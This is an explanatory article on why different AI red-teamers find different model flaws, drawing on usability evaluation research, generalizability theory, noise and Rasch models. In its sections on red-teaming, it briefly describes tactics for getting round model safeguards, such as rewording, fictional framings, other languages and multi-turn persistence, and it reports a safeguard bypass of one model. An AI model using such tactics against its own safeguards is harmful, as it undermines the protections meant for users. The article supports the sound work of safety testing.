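# Why different red-teamers find different flaws in AI models: the evaluator effect and the role of personality

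## Usability evaluation, red-teaming and the question of who finds what

The evaluator effect is the tendency of different evaluators to report different flaws when they examine the same system by the same method. Usability researchers, who study how easily people can learn and operate software, have known about it since the 1990s. They count as a flaw anything an evaluator reports as wrong, such as a button nobody can find or an error message nobody understands. *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of eleven studies, found the effect among both novice and experienced evaluators, with average agreement between two evaluators ranging from 5% to 65%.

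People who look for flaws in AI models face a similar problem. Red-teaming means deliberately probing a model for harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour so that developers can measure or fix it. Developers also cite the results when they describe a model as safe. OpenAI, for example, bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) better than GPT-5.6 Sol partly on testing by people inside and outside the company. If a red-team report lists no flaw of a certain kind, the model may not have one, or the team may have lacked the person who would have found it. If an equally competent team would have listed different flaws, the first team's results depend on who was on the team as well as on the model.

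Who tests a model can matter a great deal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after what SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* described as extensive red-teaming. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The company did not say whether its own testers had seen the behaviour before launch, so the episode cannot be used to measure the evaluator effect.

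Personality may determine which flaws a red-teamer finds, since a curious tester might explore unusual cases while an orderly one works through a list. No published study seems to have given red-teamers a personality questionnaire and compared their scores with the flaws they found. The evidence therefore has to come from related research, much of it on usability, and how much weight it deserves depends on what the people in those studies were doing.

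### How evaluators examine an interface

IEEE's overview *Usability Evaluation* separates methods in which trained evaluators inspect an interface themselves, such as heuristic evaluation and the cognitive walkthrough, from methods in which real users carry out tasks, such as the think-aloud usability test.

In a think-aloud test, a user works through tasks with a system and says their thoughts aloud while an evaluator watches and listens. The evaluator notes where the user hesitates, takes a wrong turn or complains, and lists usability problems from those moments. *What Do Usability Test Moderators Say?* (Hertzum and Kristoffersen, 2018) describes a test of a Danish music news site in which one task was to find out when a certain artist would play in Aarhus. *What Do Thinking-Aloud Participants Say?* (Hertzum, Borlund and Kristoffersen, 2015) explains that the evaluator sees what the user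 does and learns from the spoken commentary why the user does it and how it feels.

In the classic form of the test, users say aloud only what they are already thinking about, and the moderator says little except to remind them to keep talking. Most practitioners also ask users about their reasons and expectations. These questions bring out useful material but can change how users behave, so an evaluator who moderates the session can influence the evidence. In other tests there is no moderator, and the evaluator works from a video that the user recorded, often at home.

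The test user and the evaluator are normally different people, and either can cause two lists of flaws to differ. A talkative user gives the evaluator more information, and a distracted evaluator misses problems. To isolate the evaluator's effect, a researcher has to hold the users constant. *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) did this by having four evaluators separately analyse the same videotaped sessions, so the users could not account for differences between the four lists. By the same logic, a study that relates test users' personality to the number of problems in their sessions provides no direct evidence about evaluators, even if the two kinds of study look similar in a literature search.

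Heuristic evaluation drops the test user. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, describe it as looking at an interface and trying to form an opinion about what is good and bad in it. Collections of design guidelines at the time ran to about a thousand rules, which intimidated developers, so the two researchers worked with nine principles:

- keep the dialogue simple and natural
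- speak the user's language
- demand little of the user's memory
- be consistent
- give feedback
- mark the exits clearly
- offer shortcuts
- write good error messages
- prevent errors in the first place

One of their designs was a telephone service that returned a subscriber's name and address when the caller typed in a number. An evaluator would note that the system overwrote the number as the answer appeared, so the caller could no longer check it. In another system, an evaluator would note the message "UNKNOWN IP", where IP stood for information provider.

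The principles describe kinds of problems, but the evaluator still decides where to look and for how long. Nobody has a complete list of an interface's flaws to check the reports against. Nielsen and Molich made their own lists but had to extend them when evaluators reported problems they had missed, so they wrote only of "known" problems. People who score red-team exercises also lack a complete list of the model's flaws.

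The cognitive walkthrough is more tightly scripted. According to *Cognitive Walkthrough* (2014), a textbook chapter, it concentrates on how easy a product is to learn, and evaluators carry it out on behalf of a hypothetical user. The method grew out of a theory of learning by exploration, as Wharton, Bradford and colleagues (1992), in *Applying Cognitive Walkthroughs to More Complex User Interfaces*, explain, and its first targets were things like cash machines and airport kiosks that people use without training. The evaluators describe the user, choose some tasks and write out every action each task requires. Spencer (2000), in *The Streamlined Cognitive Walkthrough Method*, lists the four questions that they then put at every step:

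1. Will the user be trying to achieve the right effect?
2. Will the user notice that the right action is available?
3. Will the user connect that action with the effect?
4. Will the user see progress once the action is done?

In Spencer's shorter version, evaluators judge whether the user will know what to do and will know that it worked. If they cannot tell a believable story of how the user would succeed, they record a possible problem. The textbook chapter gives the example of an elderly newcomer who wants to change the search engine in Chrome. The menu they need is behind an icon of three horizontal bars, and it is hard to explain why such a user would go there.

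Wharton and colleagues point out that even this procedure gives no guidance on which tasks to select, and that evaluators often have trouble deciding how finely to divide the actions. Two teams that choose different tasks may never visit the same screen.

### What a red-teamer does

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" stood in for the Soviet Union against a blue team. The term later spread to computer security and then to AI development. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as organised testing for a system's weak points, often with the developers' cooperation, but in practice the term covers very different exercises. Some developers pick subject experts, some recruit crowdworkers or visitors at a public event, and some use one language model to attack another.

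A human red-teamer usually begins with an area of concern, such as cybersecurity or medical advice, and some idea of who might be harmed and how. The red-teamer writes a request, reads the answer and tries again with new wording, a fictional setting, another language or a slower approach over several turns. Testers may also find flaws that nobody was looking for. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) mention in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The red-teamer then documents the finding, typically with the prompt, the response, a category, and a risk rating with reasons.

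A red-teamer of this sort does the jobs of both the test user and the evaluator, producing the behaviour and recognising it as a flaw. Two red-teamers can start with different prompts, and from then on they are looking at different material. Organisers sometimes split the work. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found some exercises in which one person only wrote prompts and others in which separate people prompted, judged and reported.

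Organisers already act on the belief that it matters who tests a model. Ahmad and colleagues write that the ideal make-up of a team may vary by professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages, but they do not list personality. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge correctly whether an output is risky.

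Output rating is a narrower task than red-teaming. A rater judges finished outputs without having to elicit them, for example by marking a response as harmful or acceptable, or by choosing the better of two. Since a researcher can show every rater the same items, disagreement among raters comes from how they judge rather than where they chose to look. Someone may be good at inventing attacks but miss a subtle falsehood, or the reverse, so findings about raters apply only to the judging part of a red-teamer's work. Evaluating a videotaped usability session falls between rating and red-teaming, because the material is fixed but the evaluator must still find the moments that call for judgement.

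### Personality, and what is easily mistaken for it

A trait is a disposition that stays fairly stable over time and across situations. The standard model of traits, the Big Five, grew out of statistical analyses of the words people use to describe one another. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and a taste for new ideas. Conscientiousness covers order, persistence and self-discipline. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy, and agreeableness covers trust, sympathy and a tendency to cooperate. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxious, angry or low; some questionnaires measure its reverse, called emotional stability. Each trait is a continuous scale, and most people score near the middle of each one.

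Psychologists usually measure the Big Five by self-report. Respondents rate how well short statements describe them, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing that one keeps one's desk tidy would raise the score for conscientiousness, while agreeing that one leaves jobs half done would lower it. Questionnaires mix the two kinds of statement so that a person who agrees with everything does not score high on every trait. The score for a trait is the average over its statements, and it means little without other people's scores for comparison.

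Personality questionnaires vary widely in length. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory has two items for each trait, the Big Five Inventory has 44 items in total, and the Revised NEO Personality Inventory has 240 and divides each trait into six narrower facets. With only two items per trait, a researcher can hardly tell an orderly person from a hard-working one, which could matter in a study of how people search. Self-reports also leave out what respondents fail to notice, or prefer not to admit, about themselves.

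A red-teamer may get a model to misbehave in Danish because they are high in openness, or because they speak Danish. Speaking Danish is a form of knowledge that people acquire, like chemistry or jailbreak techniques. Skill is the ability to do a task well. It usually grows with practice and is measured by setting the task and scoring the result, whereas a personality questionnaire covers how someone typically behaves.

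Cognitive style, a person's habitual way of taking in and organising information, is harder to measure. The best-known example is field independence, the ease with which someone separates a detail from its surroundings. Psychologists commonly test it by asking people to find a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. In theory, neither end of a cognitive style is better than the other. But the hidden-shape test has right answers and a time limit, and critics have long objected that it looks like a test of ability.

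Demographic identity (age, gender, ethnicity, nationality) can come with experience that helps a person recognise a particular slur or stereotype, but it is not a measure of temperament. A study does not measure a personality trait by showing that men and women flag different outputs.

### Four explanations for differing lists

Suppose two people examine the same model, under the same instructions and for the same length of time, and come back with different lists.

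Stable personality traits might explain why red-teamers find different flaws. A conscientious tester might patiently vary one prompt, while one high in openness might try twenty subjects, and a disagreeable tester might be more willing to persist after a refusal. Researchers could test these conjectures. If they are right, the same person should show a similar pattern of findings across systems, and a personality questionnaire completed beforehand should partly predict that pattern. A consistent pattern alone would not show that personality is the cause, since training or professional habit could also produce it.

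One tester may also be more skilled than the other. Nielsen and Molich described an extreme version of this idea, in which flaws have a fixed order of difficulty and a good evaluator finds every easy flaw that a poor one finds, plus some harder ones. Every flaw on the shorter list would then also be on the longer one, and a manager would need only the best tester. In a milder and more plausible version, skilled people find more on average, with plenty of exceptions.

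Another possibility is that testers rank differently on different tasks. A nurse may spot a dangerous dose that a programmer misses, and the programmer may do far better when the subject is malware. Someone who believed this would choose testers who together cover many subjects, and worry less about finding exceptional individuals.

Chance alone can make evaluators' findings differ more than people tend to expect. Suppose two evaluators with identical ability and temperament examine an interface with ten flaws, and each independently has a 40% chance of noticing any given flaw. On average, each reports four flaws, with 1.6 appearing on both lists and 6.4 on at least one, so the two share only about a quarter of their joint findings. Red-teaming adds another source of chance, because a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next.

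More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they overlap. A curious person may spend years reading about jailbreaks, so their results would reflect both curiosity and knowledge. Watching each tester once on one model can't separate the explanations, because a long list of flaws from a single session might reflect talent, familiarity with the subject or luck.

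## How to tell stable traits from task-specific noise

To tell talent, familiarity and luck apart, a researcher has to watch several people do several tasks, some of them more than once. In 1963, Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced a framework for analyzing such data from psychological tests. They called it generalizability theory, and it is a way to estimate how well a test score would hold up under other conditions. The same arithmetic works for red-teamers.

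### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose a group of testers all do the same red-teaming tasks, and each tester's score on a task is the number of flaws they find. The average score across all testers and tasks is five. One tester generally finds one more flaw than the others, and the malware task generally yields two fewer flaws than the other tasks. This tester should therefore find four flaws in the malware task, but finds seven.

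Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, set out the standard way to write this down:

score = overall mean + person effect + task effect + residual

7 = 5 + 1 − 2 + 3

The three unexpected flaws go into the residual. The tester may have found them because he or she knows a lot about malware, which is a person-by-task effect, or happened to try a lucky prompt that morning.

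A researcher then estimates how much each part varies across the whole group. Person variance is large if some testers do better than others on everything, and task variance is large if some tasks yield far more flaws than others. Reliability, the share of the variation that would recur if someone repeated the measurement, follows from these figures. For an average over n tasks it is

reliability = person variance / (person variance + residual variance / n)

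The residual shrinks as n grows because a tester's lucky and unlucky tasks, and strong and weak subjects, tend to cancel out. The formula omits task variance because a hard task lowers all testers' scores equally, without changing their ranking. This holds only if everyone does the same tasks. Red-teamers often pick their own targets, and someone who picks an easy one will look better than they are.

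### Why one attempt at each task is not enough

If everyone does each task once, each pairing of tester and task has only one score, and no calculation can split its residual into tester-by-task interaction and chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by language models, so it uses three runs of everything.

Usability data have the same problem. In *Multilevel models*, a textbook chapter, Martin Schmettow describes an experiment in which researchers timed 41 students as they looked for information on ten university websites. He used a mixed model, a regression that treats people and tasks as samples from larger populations. Differences between the students were much smaller than the variation left over after the model accounted for students, websites and tasks. Some of that remaining variation could come from students being good at particular searches,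 and some could come from momentary distraction. Researchers have since fitted a mixed model to red-team data.

In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) report on 26 American schoolchildren who did two science investigations in May and again in October. One was to find out which paper towel soaked up the most water, and the other was to find out whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry, light or dark surroundings. Differences between pupils that held across both tasks and both dates made up only 4% of the variation in scores. Another 32% came from pupils who were consistently better at one of the two tasks, and 59% came from pupils whose better task changed between May and October. It hardly mattered which of the two trained raters scored a pupil's notebook.

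With the May scores alone, the researchers could not have separated the 32% from the 59%, and they might have attributed both to pupils having different strengths. Cronbach and three colleagues objected in 1997 that earlier studies had done this. A reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999), supported their objection, finding that both parts were substantial. Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue (2000) gave pupils the same tests on electric circuits about a month apart, and their reliability estimates also fell once they counted the occasion as a source of error.

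The exact percentages are not very reliable. Shavelson and colleagues point out that nearly all of the 26 pupils scored high, which left little room for stable differences between them. Two tasks on two dates is also a very small sample. Such estimates can be very imprecise. In the simulated data from Kishore's (2026) tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the estimated variance between three language models is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

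Other studies show the same general pattern, though. Shavelson and colleagues compared five sets of scores from tests given once in schools and the US military, and the person-by-task component (which included occasion effects) accounted for 48% to 82% of the variation. The reliability of a single task was 0.12 to 0.32. The researchers calculated that reaching 0.80 would take about 8 tasks for one of the school science tests, 17 for a test of Navy engine-room mechanics, and 35 for a test of Marine riflemen. The riflemen's tasks included giving CPR and setting up a helicopter landing zone, and this variety may explain why the same people did not excel at all of them. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* also reports person-by-task as the largest interaction, for doctors handling simulated emergencies.

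People learn from doing a task, so having everyone do each task twice doesn't cleanly separate stable traits from task-specific noise. Schmettow notes that when the test items are real-world tasks, such as driving a car or operating an infusion pump, every test is also practice. A red-teamer who once got past a safeguard by setting the request in a stage play will probably try a stage play first the next time. Remembering flaws makes testers look more consistent than they are, while uneven learning makes them look less consistent, since someone who missed the trick the first time has more room to improve.

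Researchers can avoid some of this by using equivalent tasks, which ask people to find the same kind of flaw in new material. Truly equivalent tasks are hard to make. In one of Shavelson's science tasks, pupils connected six "mystery boxes" to a circuit to work out what was inside each, and even there pupils who did well on one box often did worse on another.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

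Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised a similar division in their 2021 book *Noise*, which uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* explains the types using criminal sentencing, a standard example. Some judges are harsher than others on average, which is level noise. Judges also respond differently to particular features of a case, which is pattern noise. The same judge may also decide differently on another day, which is occasion noise.

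*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for radiation oncologists, gives the equation:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In that equation occasion noise is a subset of pattern noise. Take it out and what remains is the stable pattern, meaning a person's lasting and individual way of responding to certain cases:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

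These terms match those of generalizability theory fairly well. Level noise corresponds to person variance, the stable pattern to person-by-task variance, and occasion noise to most of the residual. Some of the residual may come from the language model's inconsistency rather than from the tester.

The two schemes differ over which differences count as error. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's actual performance, and that the rest is noise. For a company that wants to know about its employees, differences between the managers who rate them are error. But someone who wants to know why red-teamers differ is studying the raters, so level noise is what needs explaining. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* treats differences between raters as error. It reports enough level and pattern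 noise in the human labels of two AI benchmarks to change estimates of how well ChatGPT did on them.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a study with repeats finds a person variance of 0.10, a person-by-task variance of 0.25 and a residual of 0.35. The residual here is only what remains after the person-by-task part has been taken out. If each tester does n different tasks once, both of the last two parts count as error, and

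reliability = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60/n)

The reliability is 0.14 for one task, 0.45 for five and 0.77 for twenty. Reaching 0.80 would take 24 tasks, which is within the range that Shavelson and colleagues calculated for their real tests.

Doing one task twenty times is much less useful than doing twenty tasks once each. Repetition averages out the residual but doesn't reduce the person-by-task variance, so the reliability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.35/20), or 0.27, even if nobody learns from the repetition. The testers would still look very consistent, with a reliability of 0.95 for their average scores on that task, because a knack for the task counts as signal when it is the only task measured.

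The same problem appears in Kishore's simulation, which used language models as the raters. Five repeat ratings from one model with one prompt agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when other prompts and models were treated as equally acceptable. Taking five repeats instead of one raised it to 0.78, while taking one rating from each of three models raised it to 0.87.

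A company that only wants someone to test for malware has no reason to treat a tester's particular skill with malware as error. In the invented example, the reliability of a single attempt would then be 0.35/0.70, or 0.50. But the company should not expect the same person to be especially good at testing medical advice.

### Separating ability from difficulty

A count of flaws does not record which flaws a tester found, and five obscure ones may be better evidence of ability than five obvious ones. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, uses the individual hits and misses instead. In the simple form that *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies to AI coding agents, every test-taker has an ability and every problem a difficulty, both on the same scale, and

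chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An evaluator whose ability equals a flaw's difficulty has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance is 73% if the evaluator's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

The model separates an evaluator's ability from a flaw's difficulty. If evaluator A has an ability of 1 and evaluator B has an ability of 0, A finds and B misses about 24% of easy flaws (difficulty −1), while B finds and A misses about 9%. For hard flaws (difficulty 1), the figures are about 37% and 13%. In both cases, A finds about 73% of the flaws that only one of them finds. This share doesn't depend on difficulty, so a researcher can compare A and B without knowing how hard the flaws were. A researcher can likewise compare two flaws across many evaluators without knowing the evaluators' abilities.

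Like Nielsen and Molich's extreme case, the model orders flaws by difficulty, but it allows a good evaluator to miss an easy one. Schmettow and Vietze (2008) brought the wider family of such models to usability research in *Introducing item response theory for measuring usability inspection processes*. They thought the field lacked a measurement model that allowed for chance.

According to *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices*, anyone who ignores differences in difficulty and uses one average detection rate for all problems will overestimate how complete a search was. For example, suppose each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding each flaw in one half of the set and a 10% chance of finding each flaw in the other half. Using the average of 35%, one would predict that five evaluators together find 88% of the flaws, but they would actually find about 70%.

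For ratings, an extended version called the many-facet Rasch model adds a term for each rater's severity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains it for tests of people who work with AI, where a score depends on the person, the item and the rater. *VetScore* (2026) applies the model to ratings of how much harm the claims in answers to veterinary questions could do. The annotators' thresholds differed a good deal, apparently because each used the scale in their own way and not because they scored inconsistently. Papers define "severity" differently. In *VetScore* a severe annotator is more sensitive to harm, while in *Rating the Raters* (2026) a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

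The simple Rasch model gives each person only one ability. The nurse and the programmer don't fit it because each is better on their own subject, and one attempt each is too few to tell whether the misfit is a stable pattern or chance. The data also leave out flaws that no one found. In red-teaming, a tester may miss a flaw because they overlooked it or because they never wrote a prompt that could reveal it. For example, a tester who never wrote a prompt in Danish could not have found flaws that appear only in Danish.

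### How unreliable scores hide the effect of a trait

Say that a trait really is related to finding flaws, with a correlation of 0.3 between the trait and a tester's general level across all tasks. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) A researcher never sees the true values, only a questionnaire score and a flaw count, and random error in either one pulls the correlation towards zero:

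expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of flaw score)

Statisticians call this attenuation. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, which would be respectable, and the invented variances from the worked example, it looks like this:

| Tasks per person | Reliability of flaw score | Expected correlation | People needed | Total task sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
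| 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | about 760 | 760 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.18 | about 240 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.24 | about 140 | 2,800 |

The fourth column shows how many people the study would need for 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level, two-sided) if the relation is real. It uses the approximation N = 3 + (2.80/z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) and r is the expected correlation before rounding. Even with a perfectly reliable flaw score, the study would need about 107 people, because the questionnaire has measurement error.

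If 760 people each do the same single task, a correlation with openness, for example, could mean that open people are better at red-teaming or only that they are better at that task. This design needs the fewest sessions in total, which might make it attractive if testers are plentiful and their time is expensive, but skilled red-teamers are not plentiful.

A researcher can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the formula's square-root term. This widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it increases the estimate. With 100 people doing one task each, an observed correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.29. After correction, the estimate is 0.30 and the interval runs from about −0.3 to nearly 0.9, which rules out very little.

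### What large differences and weak correlations mean

Person variance includes the effects of anything that differs between people and lasts as long as the study, such as years of practice, fluency in several languages, a faster computer, a quiet office or proper pay. One tester may therefore outperform another month after month for reasons unrelated to personality. Even if person variance made up 90% of all variation, personality could still contribute nothing.

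Differences between testers can be stable even if they correlate only weakly with a questionnaire, so a weak correlation is not a reason to dismiss them as noise. In the invented example, half of the variation on a single task is stable (0.10 + 0.25 out of 0.70). A trait with a true correlation of 0.3 would account for 9% of the person variance, and so for little more than 1% of the variation on that task. Nearly all of the stable differences would have some other source.

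Traits could also matter without correlating with the total score. If conscientious testers do better at tasks that reward patience and worse at tasks that reward wild guesses, their average will be ordinary, and the trait will show up only in the person-by-task part. Or a trait might be related to how much someone's results vary from one attempt to the next. Most analyses assume that this variation is the same for everyone, but Rast and Clayson's version of the theory does not.

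The volunteers may also be too much alike. If only very curious people sign up for red-teaming, curiosity cannot explain much of the difference between them, even if it is why they are all good at it.

### A study that could separate the parts

The best design would be crossed, with every person doing every task. A researcher might choose ten kinds of task, such as malware, medical advice and ethnic slurs, and write two equivalent versions of each, making twenty sessions per tester. With the invented variances, the average score would have a reliability of 0.70. Twenty different kinds of task would give a slightly better 0.77, and the study would need about 140 people instead of 150, but the repeats allow the researcher to estimate each variance separately.

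If a tester does better than expected on both malware versions, that counts towards the stable person-by-task part. If the tester does well on only one, they may have had a good day, or something in that version may have suited them. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could schedule some pairs of versions on the same day and others several weeks apart. Results that agree well within a day but poorly over weeks would point to occasion noise. Half of the testers should get the versions in reverse order, so that practice does not favour either version. Kishore warns that companies update their models without notice, so the researcher would also want to keep the model version fixed throughout.

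Testers should fill in the personality questionnaire before they start testing, because finding many flaws may lead them to rate themselves as more curious than they otherwise would. They should also take separate tests of relevant abilities, such as language skills, subject knowledge and familiarity with known jailbreaks.

The analysis could then look at each trait by itself and again among people of equal ability. If openness stops predicting which flaws people find once the researcher controls for knowledge of jailbreaks, it may still have led people to acquire that knowledge. Researchers can't assign personalities at random, so they would need to start following people before those people took up red-teaming to find out.

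## How far evaluators agree about the same system

Usability researchers have seldom had the money for a study like that. Usually several evaluators examine one system once, and somebody compares their lists.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is any-two agreement. For two evaluators, A and B, it is

flaws that both reported / (A's flaws + B's flaws − flaws that both reported)

The part in brackets is the number of flaws that at least one of the two evaluators reported, and the subtraction keeps shared flaws from counting twice. With more than two evaluators, a researcher calculates the figure for every pair, such as the six pairs among four evaluators, and averages the results.

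In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues give an example from a study of the United Airlines website. Evaluator Y reported 14 flaws, Evaluator C reported 17, and 10 were on both lists. Together they reported 14 + 17 − 10 = 21 different flaws, so their agreement was 10/21, or 48%.

A simpler measure is the detection rate, the share of all the flaws in a system that one evaluator finds. Without a complete list of flaws, though, researchers have to divide by the number of distinct flaws that all the evaluators found together, as Sauro explains in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* An evaluator who works alone therefore has a detection rate of 100%. Two evaluators average at least 50%, even if they have no flaw in common. Each additional evaluator tends to find new flaws, which lowers the others' rates even though they found just as many flaws as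 before.

In many other fields, researchers measure agreement between raters with kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, Lewis and Sauro imagine two people who each answer the same 50 yes-or-no questions about a product. Both say yes to 25 questions, both say no to 15, and they disagree about 10, so they agree 80% of the time. Each says yes to 60% of the questions, so they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, by chance. Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance (0.80 − 0.52) by the most that was possible (1 − 0.52), which gives 0.58.

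Kappa is suitable when people judge the same items, as raters of AI outputs do, but not when they have to find the items first. Nobody can count the flaws that both evaluators overlooked, so the number of times "both said no" is always zero. For Y and C, the formula gives a kappa of −0.32, which would mean that they agreed less than chance predicts, even though they found ten of the same flaws.

Any-two agreement is a demanding measure. The two identical evaluators in the earlier example, who each had a 40% chance of noticing any flaw, shared only a quarter of their findings. If all flaws are equally easy to find and the evaluators work independently, a formula that Law and Hvannberg give in *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests* recovers the chance p of finding a flaw from the agreement A:

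p = 2A / (1 + A)

An agreement of 48% would correspond to evaluators who each find about 65% of the flaws. Lewis and Sauro point out that nobody has published a standard error for any-two agreement, so the averages below come without a margin of error. Several come from only a handful of evaluators.

### Four people watching the same recordings

In the 1998 study by Jacobsen and colleagues, four evaluators found a total of 93 flaws in four videotaped sessions. All four found 20% of the flaws, and 46% were on only one evaluator's list. According to the consultancy Userfocus, a typical evaluator found about half of the 93. Sauro puts the average agreement between any two evaluators at 42%.

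The United Airlines study had a similar design but imitated the hurried way many companies now work. Sixteen people, with no moderator present, had recorded themselves thinking aloud as they looked for a nonstop flight from Denver to Los Angeles. Four researchers watched the videos separately and were told only to enter "issues and problems" in a spreadsheet. One had observed about a hundred such sessions before, two more than 500 each, and the fourth over ten thousand.

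The four evaluators made 119 entries. Eighteen repeated, in other words, something the same evaluator had already reported. Merging entries from different evaluators that seemed to describe the same thing removed another 40, and the researchers then discarded 23 that they considered suggestions or harmless observations, which left 38 flaws. Seven were on all four lists, six on three, seven on two, and 18 on just one. Any-two agreement averaged 41% across the six pairs of evaluators and ranged from 25% to 48%. A second study of the same website used 24 silent recordings instead of the spoken commentary, and agreement averaged 34%.

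Seven of the 38 flaws were on all four lists, and 18 were on only one. The average flaw was on about two lists. If each evaluator had had the same chance of noticing every flaw, we would expect about two flaws to be on all four lists and about eleven to be on only one. Probably some flaws were much more obvious than others, or certain evaluators were more likely to notice certain flaws.

The most experienced evaluator also missed flaws that a less experienced one found. Evaluator E had by far the most experience and the longest final list, with 26 flaws. Y had the shortest, with 14. Only eight flaws were on both lists, so E missed six of Y's 14. Even if E had found all 14, their agreement would have been only 14/26, or 54%, because any-two agreement falls when one list is longer than the other.

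Merging and pruning the spreadsheet entries changed how the evaluators ranked by number of flaws found. C went from 35 entries to 17 flaws, while D went from 22 entries to 21 flaws and moved from last place to second.

### Molich's comparative evaluations

The evaluators in these two studies did not have to choose tasks or recruit users. Rolf Molich, a Danish usability consultant, wanted to know what happens when professionals do the whole job, so in 1998 he began a series of Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE). In a CUE study, several organisations evaluate the same product and then compare their results at a workshop (Molich, 2010).

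In CUE-1, four teams evaluated a desktop calendar program. They reported 162 problems, only one of which all four teams had found. Two of the teams reported 100 different problems between them and had two in common. Agreement averaged about 4% across all pairs of teams. Sauro lists 7% for CUE-2 and, for CUE-4, 10.5% for teams that inspected the interface themselves and 17% for teams that tested it with users.

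Critics objected that the teams were free to choose their own methods, tasks and users, so nobody could tell what had caused the differences. Molich thought the comparisons should include that freedom, since clients who hire a usability team usually get whatever methods and tasks the team prefers. *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* (Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues, 2011) mentions a comparison by Molich and three colleagues in which nine teams tested one website and differed markedly in the tasks they set and in how they reported their results.

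Later rounds removed some of this freedom. For CUE-9, in 2011, everyone received recordings of five people using the website of U-Haul, an American firm that rents out removal vans, to price a move to Denver. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) reports the results for 19 experienced professionals, nine of whom watched moderated sessions and ten unmoderated ones. Any-two agreement was about 30% in both groups, lower than among the four evaluators of 1998, despite the participants' experience.

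Capra's 2006 study, *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, had the most evaluators and the least material to watch. Its 44 evaluators, a mix of practitioners and graduate students, all watched the same ten-minute recording. The table compares the studies in which evaluators watched the same sessions and for which both measures are available.

| Study | Evaluators | Recordings | Average detection rate | Any-two agreement |
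|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen and colleagues | 4 | 4 | about 50% | 42% |
| United Airlines, with sound | 4 | 16 | 51% | 41% |
| CUE-9, with moderator | 9 | 5 | 33% | about 30% |
| CUE-9, without moderator | 10 | 5 | 32% | about 30% |
| Capra | 44 | 1 | 22% | 37% |

Capra's evaluators had the lowest detection rate in the table, but they agreed with one another more than the CUE-9 participants did. Their detection rate was low partly because 44 people had contributed to the pool of known flaws. When Capra simulated studies with only a few evaluators, each evaluator looked more thorough.

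### The effect of watching the same users

Agreement was 4% in CUE-1 and about 30% in CUE-9, which suggests that it depends heavily on whether evaluators see the same material. To measure this effect, Sauro collected 33 average agreement rates from published and unpublished studies. They ranged from 4% to 75%, with a median of 27%. The median was 59% where evaluators had watched the same users, and 17% where they had watched different users or inspected the interface themselves.

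The 59% is probably too optimistic, because it came from only nine averages in six papers. Sauro and colleagues later added the two CUE-9 figures and reported that the average for controlled studies had fallen from 59% to 48%, but the 59% was a median and the 48% is a mean. In Sauro's list, the mean fell from 52% to 48% and the median fell from 59% to 42%.

Three of the highest figures on the list, from 59% to 75%, come from one paper by Vermeeren, van Kesteren and Bekker (2003). Only two evaluators examined each of its three products, and they had five videos in all. The mean of the other eight figures is about 42%, and adding the two United Airlines studies hardly changes it. About 40% therefore seems a better guess than 59% for the agreement between two people who watch the same recordings.

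The difference between 17% and 40% is only a rough measure of the effect of control, because the controlled and uncontrolled studies also differ in other ways. For example, people who inspect an interface freely can report a flaw on any screen, while people who watch recordings mostly see the screens that the users visited.

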